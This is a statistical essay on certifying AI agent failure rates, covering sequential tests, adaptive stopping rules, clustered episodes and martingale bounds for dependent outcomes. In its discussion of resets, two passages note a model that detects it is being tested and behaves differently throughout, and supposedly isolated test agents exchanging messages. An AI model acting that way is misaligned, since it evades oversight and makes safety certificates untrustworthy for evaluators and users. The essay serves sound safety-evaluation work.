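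With the sound option and an absolute margin, PyDSMC uses the worst-case Clopper-Pearson sample size, which is 9,701 episodes for a margin of one percentage point. Certifying the 1% limit needs fewer episodes if the user instead combines the sound option with a fixed 299 episodes and a two-sided confidence of 90%, which leaves a 5% error probability at the upper end of the confidence interval. If none of the 299 episodes fails, that upper end is just below 1%.

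The package can also stop after a set time. If a failure ends the episode early, as a collision does on this grid, an agent that often fails will complete more episodes in the same time. The number of episodes then depends on the outcomes, which the Clopper-Pearson proof does not allow for. Fixing the number of episodes in advance avoids this problem.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

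Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, is a stopping rule that allows for repeated checks of the results. After each episode, it measures how much better one of two hypotheses about the failure probability explains the outcomes than the other. Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons applied the test to statistical model checking in 2002.

For the 1% limit, the tester might take "p is at least 1%" as the unsafe hypothesis and "p is at most 0.2%" as the safe one. After n episodes with k failures, the likelihood ratio is

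T = (0.002^k × 0.998^(n − k)) / (0.01^k × 0.99^(n − k)).

T is the probability of the observed sequence if p = 0.2%, divided by its probability if p = 1%. T starts at 1. Each safe episode multiplies it by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each failure divides it by 5.

Wald's thresholds depend on the two error probabilities. If both are 5%, the tester certifies the agent once T reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, rejects it once T falls to 1/19, and otherwise runs another episode. Without failures, the tester certifies the agent after 366 episodes, since ln(19)/ln(0.998/0.99) = 365.8. Offsetting each failure takes ln(5)/ln(0.998/0.99), or about 200, further safe episodes.

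| Failures so far | Safe episodes needed to certify | Reject if safe episodes number at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 366 | no rejection possible |
| 1 | 566 | no rejection possible |
| 2 | 766 | 34 |
| 3 | 966 | 234 |
| 4 | 1,166 | 434 |

Every sequence that ends in certification is at least 19 times as probable under p = 0.2% as under p = 1%. The probabilities of these sequences add up to at most 1 under p = 0.2%, so the probability of certification under p = 1% is at most 1/19. This guarantee holds however often the tester looked, because the sum covers complete sequences, each ending at its own stopping point.

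Wald's upper threshold of 19 limits the probability of a wrong certificate to 1/19, or 5.3%, slightly more than the 5% the tester asked for. Wald's two thresholds keep the sum of the two error probabilities below 10%, but one of these probabilities can exceed 5%. A tester who needs a strict 5% limit on wrong certificates can raise the upper threshold to 20, which increases the number of clean episodes needed for a certificate from 366 to 373.

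Wald's test requires more clean episodes than the 299 of the fixed-size test, but an agent with a failure probability of 0.2% has at least about a 95% chance of passing it, compared with 55% for the 299-episode test. A fixed-size test with error probabilities similar to those of Wald's test would take 913 episodes and allow four failures. Wald's test takes roughly 580 episodes on average for the agent with the 0.2% failure probability, and roughly 420 for one that fails 1% of the time.

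The indifference region runs from 0.2% to 1%, and the test gives no guarantee about its verdict there. An agent with a failure probability of 0.5% has a roughly even chance of passing, and the test takes longest for such agents, about 850 episodes on average. This is harmless for a safety certificate because an agent in the region meets the 1% limit, so the only possible error is to reject it.

Model checkers often centre the region on the limit, as Reijsbergen and colleagues do in their description of the test. A tester who compared 0.5% with 1.5% would then have no guarantee that an agent failing in 1.2% of episodes has at most a 5% chance of being certified. Budde and colleagues accept the test as sound only if the region counts as the error margin. A tester who wants to enforce the 1% limit itself should set the unsafe hypothesis at exactly 1%. A later variant by Younes runs two such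 tests side by side and can return "undecided" for an agent close to the limit.

The formula for T multiplies the episodes' probabilities using the same p for each, so it assumes i.i.d. outcomes. Betting methods also use a running product, but they set each factor based on earlier episodes.

### Comparing the tests near the limit

No test can be quick, always conclusive and almost always right when the true probability is very close to the limit. Reijsbergen and colleagues classify tests by which of these properties they lack. Wald's test, and a fixed-size version of it, may return a wrong verdict more often than the stated error rate. Tests that check whether a confidence interval excludes the limit may return no verdict. The Azuma and Darling-Robbins tests, which were new to statistical model checking, stay within their stated error rate and always reach a verdict eventually, but they may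 take extremely long.

Each test has a parameter for the gap the user expects between the true probability and the limit, or the smallest gap the user cares about. Reijsbergen and colleagues ran every test 1,000 times with a limit of 20% and a true probability of 21%. They compared a parameter that matched the one-percentage-point gap with one that was ten times too large.

| Test | Correct verdicts, parameter 1 point | Average runs | Correct verdicts, parameter 10 points | Average runs |
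|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's sequential test | 94.6% | 2,140 | 65.8% | 34 |
| Fixed-size version of Wald's test | 95.1% | 4,500 | 57.7% | 57 |
| Normal interval, fixed size | 94.4% | 17,100 | 11.1% | 189 |
| Okamoto bound | 99.9% | 59,900 | 1.2% | 600 |
| Chow-Robbins | 94.5% | 17,700 | 8.1% | 191 |
| Azuma | 100% | 38,600 | 100% | 1,130,000 |
| Darling-Robbins | 100% | 170,000 | 100% | 194,000 |

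Wald's test is by far the fastest when the parameter is correct. When the parameter is wrong, every run still ends in a verdict, and a third of those verdicts are false. The interval tests are safer in that case because 87% to 99% of their runs end undecided, which is a much better result for certification than a false certificate.

The Azuma test tracks the difference between the number of failures and the number expected at the limit, which is 0.01 × n for the 1% claim. It stops when this difference exceeds a × (n + s)^(3/4) in either direction, where a and s are constants that the user chooses. This boundary grows faster than the square root of n, so random fluctuations are unlikely ever to cross it, but more slowly than n, so any true departure from the limit will eventually cross it. The error probability is at most exp(−2 × a² × √s), whatever the true p.

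This security requires many episodes when failures are rare. With the constants that Reijsbergen and colleagues recommend for a gap of one percentage point, the Azuma test certifies the 1% limit after about 38,900 episodes without a failure, more than a hundred times as many as Wald's test needs. Like the Okamoto bound, the Azuma test allows for outcomes that vary as much as flips of a fair coin. Reijsbergen and colleagues assume one fixed p throughout, but Azuma's inequality, which inspired their proof, also covers dependent outcomes.

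### Rules for a relative margin

Other stopping rules are designed for a relative margin, which no fixed number of episodes can guarantee for every p. Under the simplest, by Osamu Watanabe, the tester counts occurrences of the event of interest and stops once the count exceeds 3 × (1 + epsilon) × ln(2/delta) / epsilon². For a 10% margin (epsilon = 0.1) and 95% confidence (delta = 0.05), the tester runs episodes until 1,218 have failed.

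AdaSelect (Domingo, Gavaldà and Watanabe, 2002) stops when the observed failure rate is large compared with its Hoeffding margin. That margin ignores the variance, so the number of episodes grows with 1/p², apart from logarithmic factors, where p is the true failure rate. Testing an agent that fails a tenth as often therefore requires about a hundred times as many episodes. EBStop (Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert, 2008) uses Bernstein's inequality with a variance estimated from the outcomes so far, and its number of episodes grows only with 1/p when failures are rare.

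The AA algorithm of Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross (2000) roughly estimates the mean, then estimates the spread, and uses both to set the sample size for a final estimate of the mean. It applies to any quantity between 0 and 1. Dagum et al. proved that no rule for the same class of quantities can reduce the number of samples by more than a constant factor. EBStop comes within a logarithmic factor of this optimum and also handles quantities that can be negative.

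A constant factor can still be large. For p = 1%, a 10% margin and 99% confidence, Jegourel and colleagues report an average of 803,572 runs for AA and 175,092 for Watanabe's rule. Their own Massart-based rule averaged 122,426, but at this probability they replaced its Clopper-Pearson intervals with Agresti-Coull ones, which have no guaranteed coverage.

### A general recipe and its proof

*Adaptive Stopping Algorithms Based on Concentration Inequalities*, by Parmentier and Legay, generalizes the idea behind AdaSelect and EBStop into a two-step recipe for turning a concentration inequality into a stopping rule. A concentration inequality, such as Hoeffding's, is any bound on the probability that an average differs from its expected value by at least a given amount.

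First, the tester divides the error probability delta among all possible looks, allotting delta/(t(t + 1)) to the look after episode t. The first three looks get delta/2, delta/6 and delta/12, and the infinite sum is delta. The tester then chooses the margin c_t so that the observed rate m_t differs from the true mean by more than c_t with probability at most delta/(t(t + 1)). With probability at least 1 − delta, every m_t is therefore within c_t of the true mean, however long the test runs.

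Second, the tester stops as soon as

m_t ≥ c_t × (1 + 1/epsilon).

If all the margins hold, the true mean is at least m_t − c_t, which is at least c_t/epsilon when testing stops. So c_t is at most epsilon times the true mean, and the estimate has the required relative precision.

Dividing delta among infinitely many looks widens the margin less than one might expect, because Hoeffding's margin depends on the error probability only through its logarithm. After 10,000 episodes, with delta at 5%, the margin is 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a single look. Narrowing it to 1.4 points would take roughly seven times as many episodes. Checking only at geometrically spaced sample sizes reduces calculation, but the test may then run past the point where it could have stopped.

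The theorem requires a nonzero true mean, which matters for safety because if the agent never fails, m_t stays at zero and the rule never stops testing. Parmentier and Legay estimate the probability of success in parallel, which yields an absolute margin for rare failures. But their implementation only checks whether to stop after it has seen at least one success and one failure, so it would never stop testing a perfect agent.

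The paper's printed formula for the margin c_t omits a factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which doubles the total error budget. Solving the two-sided Hoeffding inequality gives the square root of ln(2t(t + 1)/delta)/(2t). The version for rare events uses a Chernoff bound that contains the unknown standard deviation, and the theorem does not cover using an estimate in its place. This bound also holds only for sufficiently small deviations. At p = 1% and delta = 5%, the margins c_t meet that condition only after about 1,900 episodes.

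In experiments with p, delta and an absolute margin all equal to 0.1%, that version needed about 120,000 runs on average, compared with 230,000 for EBStop and 20 million for AdaSelect. Okamoto's bound, which fixes the number of runs in advance, required 3.8 million, so AdaSelect did worse than using no stopping rule. With a margin ten times smaller, EBStop needed fewer runs than the new rule, 10 million compared with 16 million.

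Parmentier and Legay also claim that, with probability 1 − delta, their algorithm stops at the first step n where c_n is at most epsilon times the mean, but their proof does not establish this. To show that the algorithm rarely runs past n, they apply the concentration inequality to the event that m_n exceeds the mean by no more than c_n. That event has a probability close to 1, and the inequality bounds only the probability that m_n exceeds the mean by more than c_n.

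The claim fails even for an outcome that always equals 1. With Hoeffding's margins, epsilon = 10% and delta = 5%, the claimed stopping point is step 861, but the algorithm stops at step 1,067. When all the margins hold, the algorithm stops no later than the first step where c_t is at most epsilon/(1 + 2 × epsilon) times the mean. With epsilon = 10%, this bound is about 44% more episodes than claimed, ignoring logarithmic factors. The error affects only the predicted length of the test, and the precision guarantee still follows from the argument above.

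### The same recipe with dependent episodes

Parmentier and Legay define a concentration inequality for i.i.d. outcomes, reasoning that simulations generally run independently and the model does not change between them. Their proof uses independence only through that inequality. Adding the error probabilities of the separate looks at the data does not require independence, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

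When test episodes are dependent, a tester can replace Hoeffding's inequality with the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality. *Anytime-valid simulation-based hypothesis testing* (2026) states this inequality for outcomes that may depend on the past, with the same constant as Hoeffding's. The bound also applies to the differences X_i − p_i between each outcome and its conditional failure probability, because given the past, each difference takes one of two values that lie 1 apart. The margins c_t therefore stay the same.

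The proof also assumes identical distribution, since it compares every m_t with one fixed mean. If the p_i vary, their average over the first t episodes replaces that mean. The short argument for precision still holds, so when the rule stops, the observed rate is within a relative margin epsilon of the average p_i up to that point. But the prediction of when the rule stops no longer holds, because an agent that becomes safer during testing can keep delaying the stopping point, and the test may never end.

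Using the same margins, the tester certifies that the average conditional failure probability so far is at most 1% once the observed failure rate plus the one-sided margin is at most 1%. If there are no failures, this takes about 133,000 episodes. Checking the Hoeffding bound only once takes 14,979 episodes, and Wald's test, which assumes i.i.d. outcomes, takes 366.

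## What correlation between episodes does to the evidence

A tester who suspects that episodes are related can sometimes measure how strongly their outcomes are correlated and widen the error margin to match, instead of using a bound that allows for every kind of dependence. Survey statisticians use this method, and AI evaluators have adopted it. It works when related episodes fall into many separate groups, but no number of episodes is enough if one hidden fact affects the whole test.

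### The inflation factor

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 episodes as 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks. The attempts at one task form a cluster. We assume that the clusters are independent, that each episode fails with probability p, and that any two outcomes in the same cluster have correlation rho, called the intraclass correlation. If one episode in a cluster fails, each of the others fails with probability p + rho × (1 − p). With p = 1% and rho = 0.2, a single failure raises the failure probability of every other episode in its cluster from 1% to 20.8%.

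The effect on the observed failure rate takes three steps to derive.

1. One outcome has variance v = p(1 − p).
2. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair of different outcomes. A cluster of m episodes has m variances of size v and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance rho × v. The number of failures in the cluster therefore has variance m × v × (1 + (m − 1) × rho).
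3. Independent clusters have no covariance with each other, so their variances add. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the observed failure rate over all n episodes, (v/n) × (1 + (m − 1) × rho).

If the episodes were independent, the variance would be v/n, so clustering multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1) × rho. Statisticians call this factor the design effect, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For m = 20 and rho = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The effective sample size is 1,000/4.8, or about 208, and the standard error is about 2.2 times as large as the formula for independent episodes gives.

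More attempts at the same tasks add little evidence. For k tasks with m attempts each, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the effective sample size as k × m/(1 + (m − 1) × rho), where rho is the correlation between attempts at the same task. As m grows, this approaches k/rho, so 50 tasks with rho = 0.2 provide at most as much information as 250 independent episodes, however many attempts the tester runs.

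When clusters differ in size, the exact factor uses an average cluster size that weights each cluster by its size, because most episodes belong to the larger clusters. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examines a dataset of 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, where the plain average is 50 solutions per question and the weighted average is 61. The paper's formula gives an effective size of 812. Resampling whole questions to estimate how much a threshold set from the data would vary gives an effective size of about 1,300. The effective size therefore depends on the statistic the tester computes as well as on the data.

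### Clustered standard errors in AI evaluation

The tester rarely knows rho, but can estimate its effect from the outcomes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended that AI evaluators use clustered standard errors, which social scientists had developed for the same problem. To calculate one, the tester adds up the scores' deviations from the overall mean within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. If scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the mean, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

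Miller compared the two standard errors on three language-model benchmarks. Clustering raised the standard error by 10% on RACE-H, a reading test, and tripled it on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. On MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.88. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions provide as much information as about 700 independent ones, and rho is about 0.28.

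An agent benchmark can have clusters at two levels. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which measures whether agents break EU law, contains 600 user requests that its developers derived from 60 originals, and runs each request ten times, for a total of 6,000 runs. The developers average the ten runs into one score per request, so that repeated runs do not count as separate evidence, and then group the 600 scores into 60 clusters, one for each original.

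Measured correlations between repeated agent runs are often high. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran models 64 times on each question of two benchmarks. On GAIA, which tests general assistants, the correlation rho ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, which tests document retrieval, it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight model setups. GPT-5's 1,664 attempts at the 26 hardest GAIA questions, with rho = 0.629, have an effective sample size of about 41.

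One formula in the paper treats all attempts as independent and divides the variance by their total number. For the 1,664 attempts, it gives a margin of about 2.4 percentage points. The interval in the paper's results is far wider, from 28.1% to 60.4%, which is about what the design effect implies. An evaluator who used the formula would report a margin almost seven times too small.

Mustahsan and colleagues regard a high rho as a good sign because it means the agent behaves consistently on each task, but for certification it also means that repeated attempts at the same task add little evidence. They also show that, for a fixed number of attempts, the variance falls as the number of tasks rises. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 400 attempts spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 attempts spread over ten. A tester with enough tasks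 should therefore attempt each one once.

Correlation can be much weaker in other settings. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied an agent that writes to its own store of information, using 360 runs, ten for each of 36 facts. The correlation was 0.077 and the design effect was 1.69. A confidence interval widened by the design effect included zero, but one from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole facts, did not. The result was close enough to the boundary that the choice of method decided the conclusion. The paper relies on the bootstrap because it approximates the distribution of the statistic, whereas the design effect corrects only the variance.

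Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap don't help when no episode fails. The clustered standard error is then zero, like the Wald interval's, and every bootstrap resample contains zero failures. Without failures, the outcomes also contain no information about rho, the correlation between failures. The GAIA and FRAMES figures can't fill in for rho because they describe correct answers, and an agent's rare safety failures may cluster quite differently.

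### Clean runs with clustered tasks

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution. A simpler method is to divide the number of episodes by the design effect and put the result into the binomial formula. Kaur calls this a heuristic, because the design effect corrects a variance and not the probability of a run with no failures.

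Clustering makes failure-free runs more likely at the same average failure rate. In its guide to agent evaluations, Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate passes three trials in a row with probability 0.75³, or 42%. This is correct for one task with independent trials. But if the 75% is an average over two equally common tasks, one with a success rate of 100% and the other 50%, three trials of a randomly chosen task all succeed with probability 56%.

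The same effect weakens a safety test. An agent with an average failure probability of 1% has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 independent episodes without a failure and so passing the test. If the 300 episodes are instead 20 attempts at each of 15 tasks, with a correlation of rho = 0.2 within each task, the chance of passing rises to 32% under the beta-binomial model. It rises to 48% if about 5% of tasks have a failure probability of 20.8% and the rest are perfectly safe, although the mean and the correlation are the same.

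| Method, for 20 attempts per task and rho = 0.2 | Clean episodes needed for the 1% limit |
|---|---|
| Independent episodes | 299 |
| Beta-binomial model | 800 |
| A few risky tasks, all others perfectly safe | 1,240 |
| Dividing by the design effect | about 1,435 |

If tasks are independent and attempts are independent given the task, the third row is the worst case, because no other distribution of risk across tasks with the same mean and correlation makes a clean run more likely. A tester who can justify rho ≤ 0.2 could therefore certify the limit after 1,240 clean episodes on 62 tasks. The shortcut is too cautious here, but the tester still needs evidence for the value of rho from something other than the clean run.

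Developers' reports often omit the information needed for any of these calculations. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts with a harmful response. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that produce harmful responses, but not the share of responses that are harmful. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found none that reported how the outcomes depended on each other.

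### Why no clean run certifies the marginal probability

Clusters weaken the evidence only to a limited extent because the test contains many of them. Now suppose that the whole test is a single cluster. The software image for the agent's environment has a 6% chance of containing a faulty configuration file, and whether it does is settled before testing starts. If it does, the agent deletes the protected file in every episode. Otherwise, the agent never deletes it.

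Each episode's marginal failure probability is 6%, six times the 1% limit, but a run of 300 episodes has a 94% chance of being clean, and so does a run of a million. A tester who certifies the limit after a clean run will therefore wrongly certify that the marginal probability is within it 94% of the time, although the stated maximum error rate is 5%. Any two outcomes have correlation 1, so the inflation factor for n episodes is n and the effective sample size is 1.

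A stricter rule for interpreting the outcomes cannot fix this. Suppose a procedure wrongly certifies an agent at most 5% of the time whenever the marginal failure probability exceeds 1%, however the episodes depend on each other. The procedure may use any number of episodes and any stopping rule.

1. Take any agent that meets the 1% limit, and let c be the probability that the procedure certifies it.
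2. Construct a second agent. With probability r, slightly above 1%, a hidden cause makes all its episodes fail. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the first agent.
3. The second agent's marginal failure probability is at least r, so it violates the limit, and the procedure may certify it at most 5% of the time.
4. With probability 1 − r the hidden cause is absent and the procedure sees the same outcomes as for the first agent. It therefore certifies the second agent with probability at least (1 − r) × c.
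5. Hence (1 − r) × c ≤ 0.05. Since r can be as close to 1% as we like, c is at most 0.05/0.99, or about 5.05%.

The procedure therefore certifies any good agent, even one that never fails, with probability at most 5.05%. A tester could do almost as well by running no episodes and certifying one agent in twenty at random. Reading full transcripts does not help if the two agents' transcripts look the same whenever the cause is absent. The tester needs either an assumption that limits dependence or a way to observe the cause directly.

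A clean run establishes a very weak bound even without an assumption about how episodes are correlated. If the marginal failure probability is above 95%, the first episode is safe less than 5% of the time, and a longer clean run is no more likely than a safe first episode. One clean episode therefore shows with 95% confidence that the marginal failure probability is at most 95%, and a million clean episodes give no tighter bound without such an assumption.

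Even weak correlation limits the evidence a test can provide if it extends over the whole test. When every pair of episodes has correlation rho, the effective sample size never exceeds 1/rho. A correlation of 0.01, too small to notice in most data, limits the effective sample size to 100. An assessor could instead assign a prior probability to a hidden cause, but the conclusion would then depend on that prior.

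### What remains true about the agent tested

The clean run is still good evidence about the agent in the state tested. Once the configuration file has been randomly set, the episodes are i.i.d., and a clean run of 299 supports the claim that this agent, on this image, fails in at most 1% of episodes. In this extreme example, a single safe episode proves that the image is sound.

As with the faulty tool version, the claim about the tested agent applies in deployment only while the tested image stays in use and nothing else changes. If each customer installs a newly built image with its own 6% risk, about 6% of customers get an agent that always fails. If all customers share one new image, either all of their agents fail or none do.

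To learn the marginal probability, the tester has to repeat the random event that creates the risk. If 49 independently built images all produce a safe episode, the probability of a faulty image is at most 6% at 95% confidence, because 0.94^49 is about 4.8%. Reaching the 1% limit takes 299 images. One episode per image is enough in this example, because further episodes on the same image add no information.

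### What resets between episodes can achieve

Testers can respond to this argument by starting each episode in a fresh environment with an empty memory, keeping the model's weights fixed, using a new random seed and drawing a new task at random. Let A stand for everything that stays the same throughout the test, including the weights, the instructions and the design of the environment. Each outcome then depends only on A and on that episode's own task, seed and environment. If the tester draws these independently from the same distributions and nothing carries over between episodes, the outcomes are i.i.d. given A. All the methods for i.i.d. episodes then apply to the failure probability of the agent with that A.

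Each measure removes one kind of dependence and leaves others.

| Measure | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh environment | Leftover files, cached data and damage from earlier episodes | Faults in the common image, shared hardware and outside services |
| Cleared memory | Lessons and notes from earlier episodes | Records outside the agent's own memory, and the untested effects of memory in deployment |
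| Frozen weights and instructions | Learning and updates between episodes | Any flaw that training has already put into the model |
| New random seeds | Repetition of the same random choices | Behaviour that does not depend on the seed |
| Randomly drawn tasks | Clusters of attempts at one task, if each draw is separate | Gaps in the task collection, and differences from users' tasks |

A fresh environment can reproduce the same fault every time. In Anthropic's experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks when the system stopped any container that exceeded its recommended resources, and 0.5% when there was no limit. Anthropic found that most tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. In a safety test, a crash may instead raise the score, since an agent that runs out of memory at step 30 cannot delete a file at step 90. The tester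 would record the episode as safe unless the rules treat crashes separately.

Time can also link otherwise separate episodes. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the service that runs the model, though they did not formally measure the effect. They suggest running tests at several times and on several days. This samples the service's condition several times instead of once, but 300 episodes run over three days still provide only three samples of day-to-day variation.

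Randomly chosen tasks can still produce correlated episodes. If a collection contains ten variants of each template, drawing a template at random and running all ten variants produces clusters of correlated episodes. Drawing each task separately from the whole collection makes the draws independent, even if two tasks share a template. The measured failure probability applies only to that collection and does not account for traps absent from its tasks.

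Interactive attacks make it unclear what counts as one episode, because an expert attacker may send a hundred prompts and base each one on the last reply. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or seed and no shared state. Counting the prompts separately would multiply the apparent evidence by a hundred.

Resets also cannot stop an agent from recognising that it is being tested. Kaur considers a model that chooses one strategy when it detects a test and follows it throughout. Because all the outcomes reflect that one choice, further prompts provide more evidence about the strategy but none about how the model behaves when it detects no test. A certificate based on these outcomes would be correct only for test conditions.

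The tester must also check that the separation works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated test agents had exchanged messages.

If testers clear the agent's memory before each episode but the deployed agent keeps its memory, the test supports a claim only about the first episode after a reset, while users work with an agent that has accumulated weeks of notes. A tester can reduce this mismatch by making each episode longer, for example by treating a month of simulated work as one episode. The episodes are still independent, but the tester needs 299 simulated months instead of 299 short tasks.

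### Logs from deployed systems

Sometimes the only evidence is a log from a system already in use, which the tester cannot reset. *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) proposes a method for this situation. It assumes the tester can observe the system but cannot start it in a chosen state or request more runs. The method counts how many of the available records satisfy the property, then returns either "don't know" or a verdict with a p-value, which is the probability of evidence at least this strong if the verdict were wrong.

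Håkan Younes replied within months in *“Black-Box” Probabilistic Verification* (2004). He accepts the aim but objects to several steps. The records must represent the system's behaviour, and a tester who did not collect them has to take this on trust. The tester also cannot promise a given level of confidence in advance, because the p-value depends on the records available. In one of Younes's examples, the threshold is 1% and the event occurs in 5 of 501 records. Under his rule, the tester would conclude that the event's probability is at least 1%, with a p-value of 0.562. Under Sen and colleagues' rule, the tester would conclude that it is below 1%, with a p-value of 0.614. Both p-values are too high for either result to serve as a certificate.

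A tester can restore part of the guarantee by certifying only when the p-value is at most 5% and otherwise giving no verdict. The probability of a false certificate is then at most 5%, provided the records are i.i.d. and their number does not depend on the outcomes. But the log may be too short to support any verdict.

Younes also shows how incomplete records can mislead. In his example, a system reaches a certain state within 100 time units with probability 63%, and the tester tests whether this probability is at least 90%. All 100 records stop before time 50. About 39 show the system reaching the state, and the other 61 are undecided. A tester who discards the undecided records has 39 successes out of 39 and accepts the false claim with a p-value of about 0.016. Younes instead considers every way the undecided records might have ended, which gives p-values ranging from almost 0 to almost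 1.

Agent logs can understate the failure rate when users close sessions early. Suppose 300 sessions end without a deletion, and users close another 100 before the agent has finished or reached step 200. If the tester drops the unfinished sessions, the log shows no failures in 300 sessions. But if all 100 would have ended in a deletion, the failure rate is 25%. For a safety certificate, the tester should count unfinished sessions as failures or redefine the episode so that it ends when the user leaves.

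The two papers also disagree about reusing parts of a record. When a record passes through a given state, Sen and colleagues treat the remainder as a new record starting there. Younes points out that this is valid only if the system is a Markov chain, meaning that the path to a state doesn't affect what follows. An agent that opens the protected folder after a user's warning may then behave differently from one that opens it without a warning. A tester therefore cannot pool the remainders of those two records unless the recorded state includes the whole conversation and the agent's memory.

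Both methods calculate their p-values from the binomial distribution, so they require independent outcomes as well as a representative sample. In an agent's log, one customer may account for thousands of sessions, and the agent may remember all of them. The tester can cluster the sessions by customer, and if the influence of past sessions fades, sessions far apart in time may be nearly independent. But all customers may share one model version or one outside service, and the tester cannot learn from the log how often a different version would fail. One advantage of logs over tests with resets is that they record the agent with its accumulated memory and its users' real tasks.

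## Guarantees based on each episode's probability given the past

A tester can certify a failure rate without assuming anything about how episodes depend on each other, provided that the certificate is about the conditional failure probabilities p_i. Conditioning on the past already accounts for whatever the agent remembers, has learned or has left behind. For this kind of claim, 299 episodes without a failure support the 1% limit whether or not the episodes are independent.

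### Conditioning on the past instead of factoring

Okamoto's proof uses independence only to replace the mean of a product with the product of the means. A proof for dependent episodes can instead remove the factors one at a time, starting with the last. Let Y_i = p_i − X_i. As before, the task is to bound the mean of exp(tY_1) × … × exp(tY_n) for a positive number t.

1. Consider the moment just before episode n starts. The first n − 1 factors already have fixed values, and only exp(tY_n) is still uncertain.
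2. Given the past, Y_n has mean zero and takes one of two values that lie 1 apart. The bound in Okamoto's third step therefore applies, and the conditional mean of exp(tY_n) is at most exp(t²/8), whatever the past was.
3. The mean of the whole product is therefore at most exp(t²/8) times the mean of the first n − 1 factors.
4. Repeating the argument for episode n − 1, then n − 2 and so on, gives a bound of exp(n × t²/8).

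This bound is the same as under independence, so the rest of the proof does not change. The probability that the average p_i exceeds the observed failure rate by epsilon or more is at most exp(−2 × n × epsilon²). This is the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which applies because the running sum Y_1 + … + Y_n is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, equals its present value.

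The sample sizes do not change either. After 18,445 episodes, the observed failure rate lies within one percentage point of the average p_i with 95% confidence. For the one-sided claim, 14,979 episodes without a failure are enough. Textbooks often give a weaker version of the inequality, which assumes only that each difference lies between −1 and 1. Because this range is 2 instead of 1, that version requires four times as many episodes, 73,778 for the two-sided margin.

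Statisticians also use the average p_i as a target outside AI testing. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) define it as the average conditional expectation and note that their approach does not require independence or a common mean.

The p_i depend on what counts as the past. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, distinguish the history observers can see from a fuller one that also includes whatever determines the next outcome, and define their target by the fuller one. The Azuma-Hoeffding proof works with either history, as long as it includes all earlier outcomes. If episodes run in parallel, the tester can fix an order in advance and define each episode's past as the outcomes earlier in that order.

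### Why the certificate cannot name a single failure probability

If episodes are not independent, the agent's failure probability given the past cannot be the same for every episode and every possible past. Suppose it were, so that p_i always equals the same number p. The probability of a sequence of outcomes is the product of its conditional probabilities, so "failure, safe, failure" has probability p × (1 − p) × p. Every other sequence likewise has a factor of p for each failure and 1 − p for each safe episode, so the outcomes are i.i.d. by definition.

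If 0/1 outcomes have the same conditional mean whatever the past, they are independent, because the mean of a 0/1 outcome determines its whole distribution. This doesn't hold in general when a grader can also give episodes scores between 0 and 1. Suppose that after a high score, the next score is always 0.5, and after a low score, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The conditional mean is always 0.5, but the scores are dependent because the past affects their spread.

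If p_i followed a schedule fixed in advance, the episodes would still be independent. They are dependent only if p_i varies with what happened earlier, and then the average p_i also varies with what happened. For example, an agent might fail with probability 1.5% until its first failure, learn from it, and fail with probability 0.5% from then on. Over 1,000 episodes, its average p_i is 0.55% if the first failure occurs in episode 50, and 0.70% if it occurs in episode 200.

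Two testers of identical copies of this agent may therefore get different true averages as well as different observed rates. The 95% is how often a tester's bound holds for the true average in that tester's own series. Howard and colleagues allow the target to be random in this way, although none of their applications has a random target.

### The clean-run bound on the average

Like the Okamoto bound, the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality requires about 50 times as many clean episodes as the 299-episode test. A different martingale avoids this loss. After n episodes, let

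M_n = (1 − X_1)/(1 − p_1) × … × (1 − X_n)/(1 − p_n).

Given the past, the mean of 1 − X_i is 1 − p_i, so each factor has a conditional mean of 1 and M_n has mean 1. (If p_i = 1, the episode is certain to fail and the tester can set its factor to zero.) After one failure, M_n stays at zero. If none of the n episodes fails, M_n is 1 divided by the product of the terms (1 − p_i).

The product of n non-negative numbers is at most the nth power of their average, by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. So if the average p_i is at least 1%, the product of the terms (1 − p_i) is at most 0.99^n, and a clean run of 299 episodes would make M_n at least 1/0.99^299, or about 20.2. A non-negative quantity with mean 1 reaches that level with probability at most 1/20.2, or just under 5%, by Markov's inequality.

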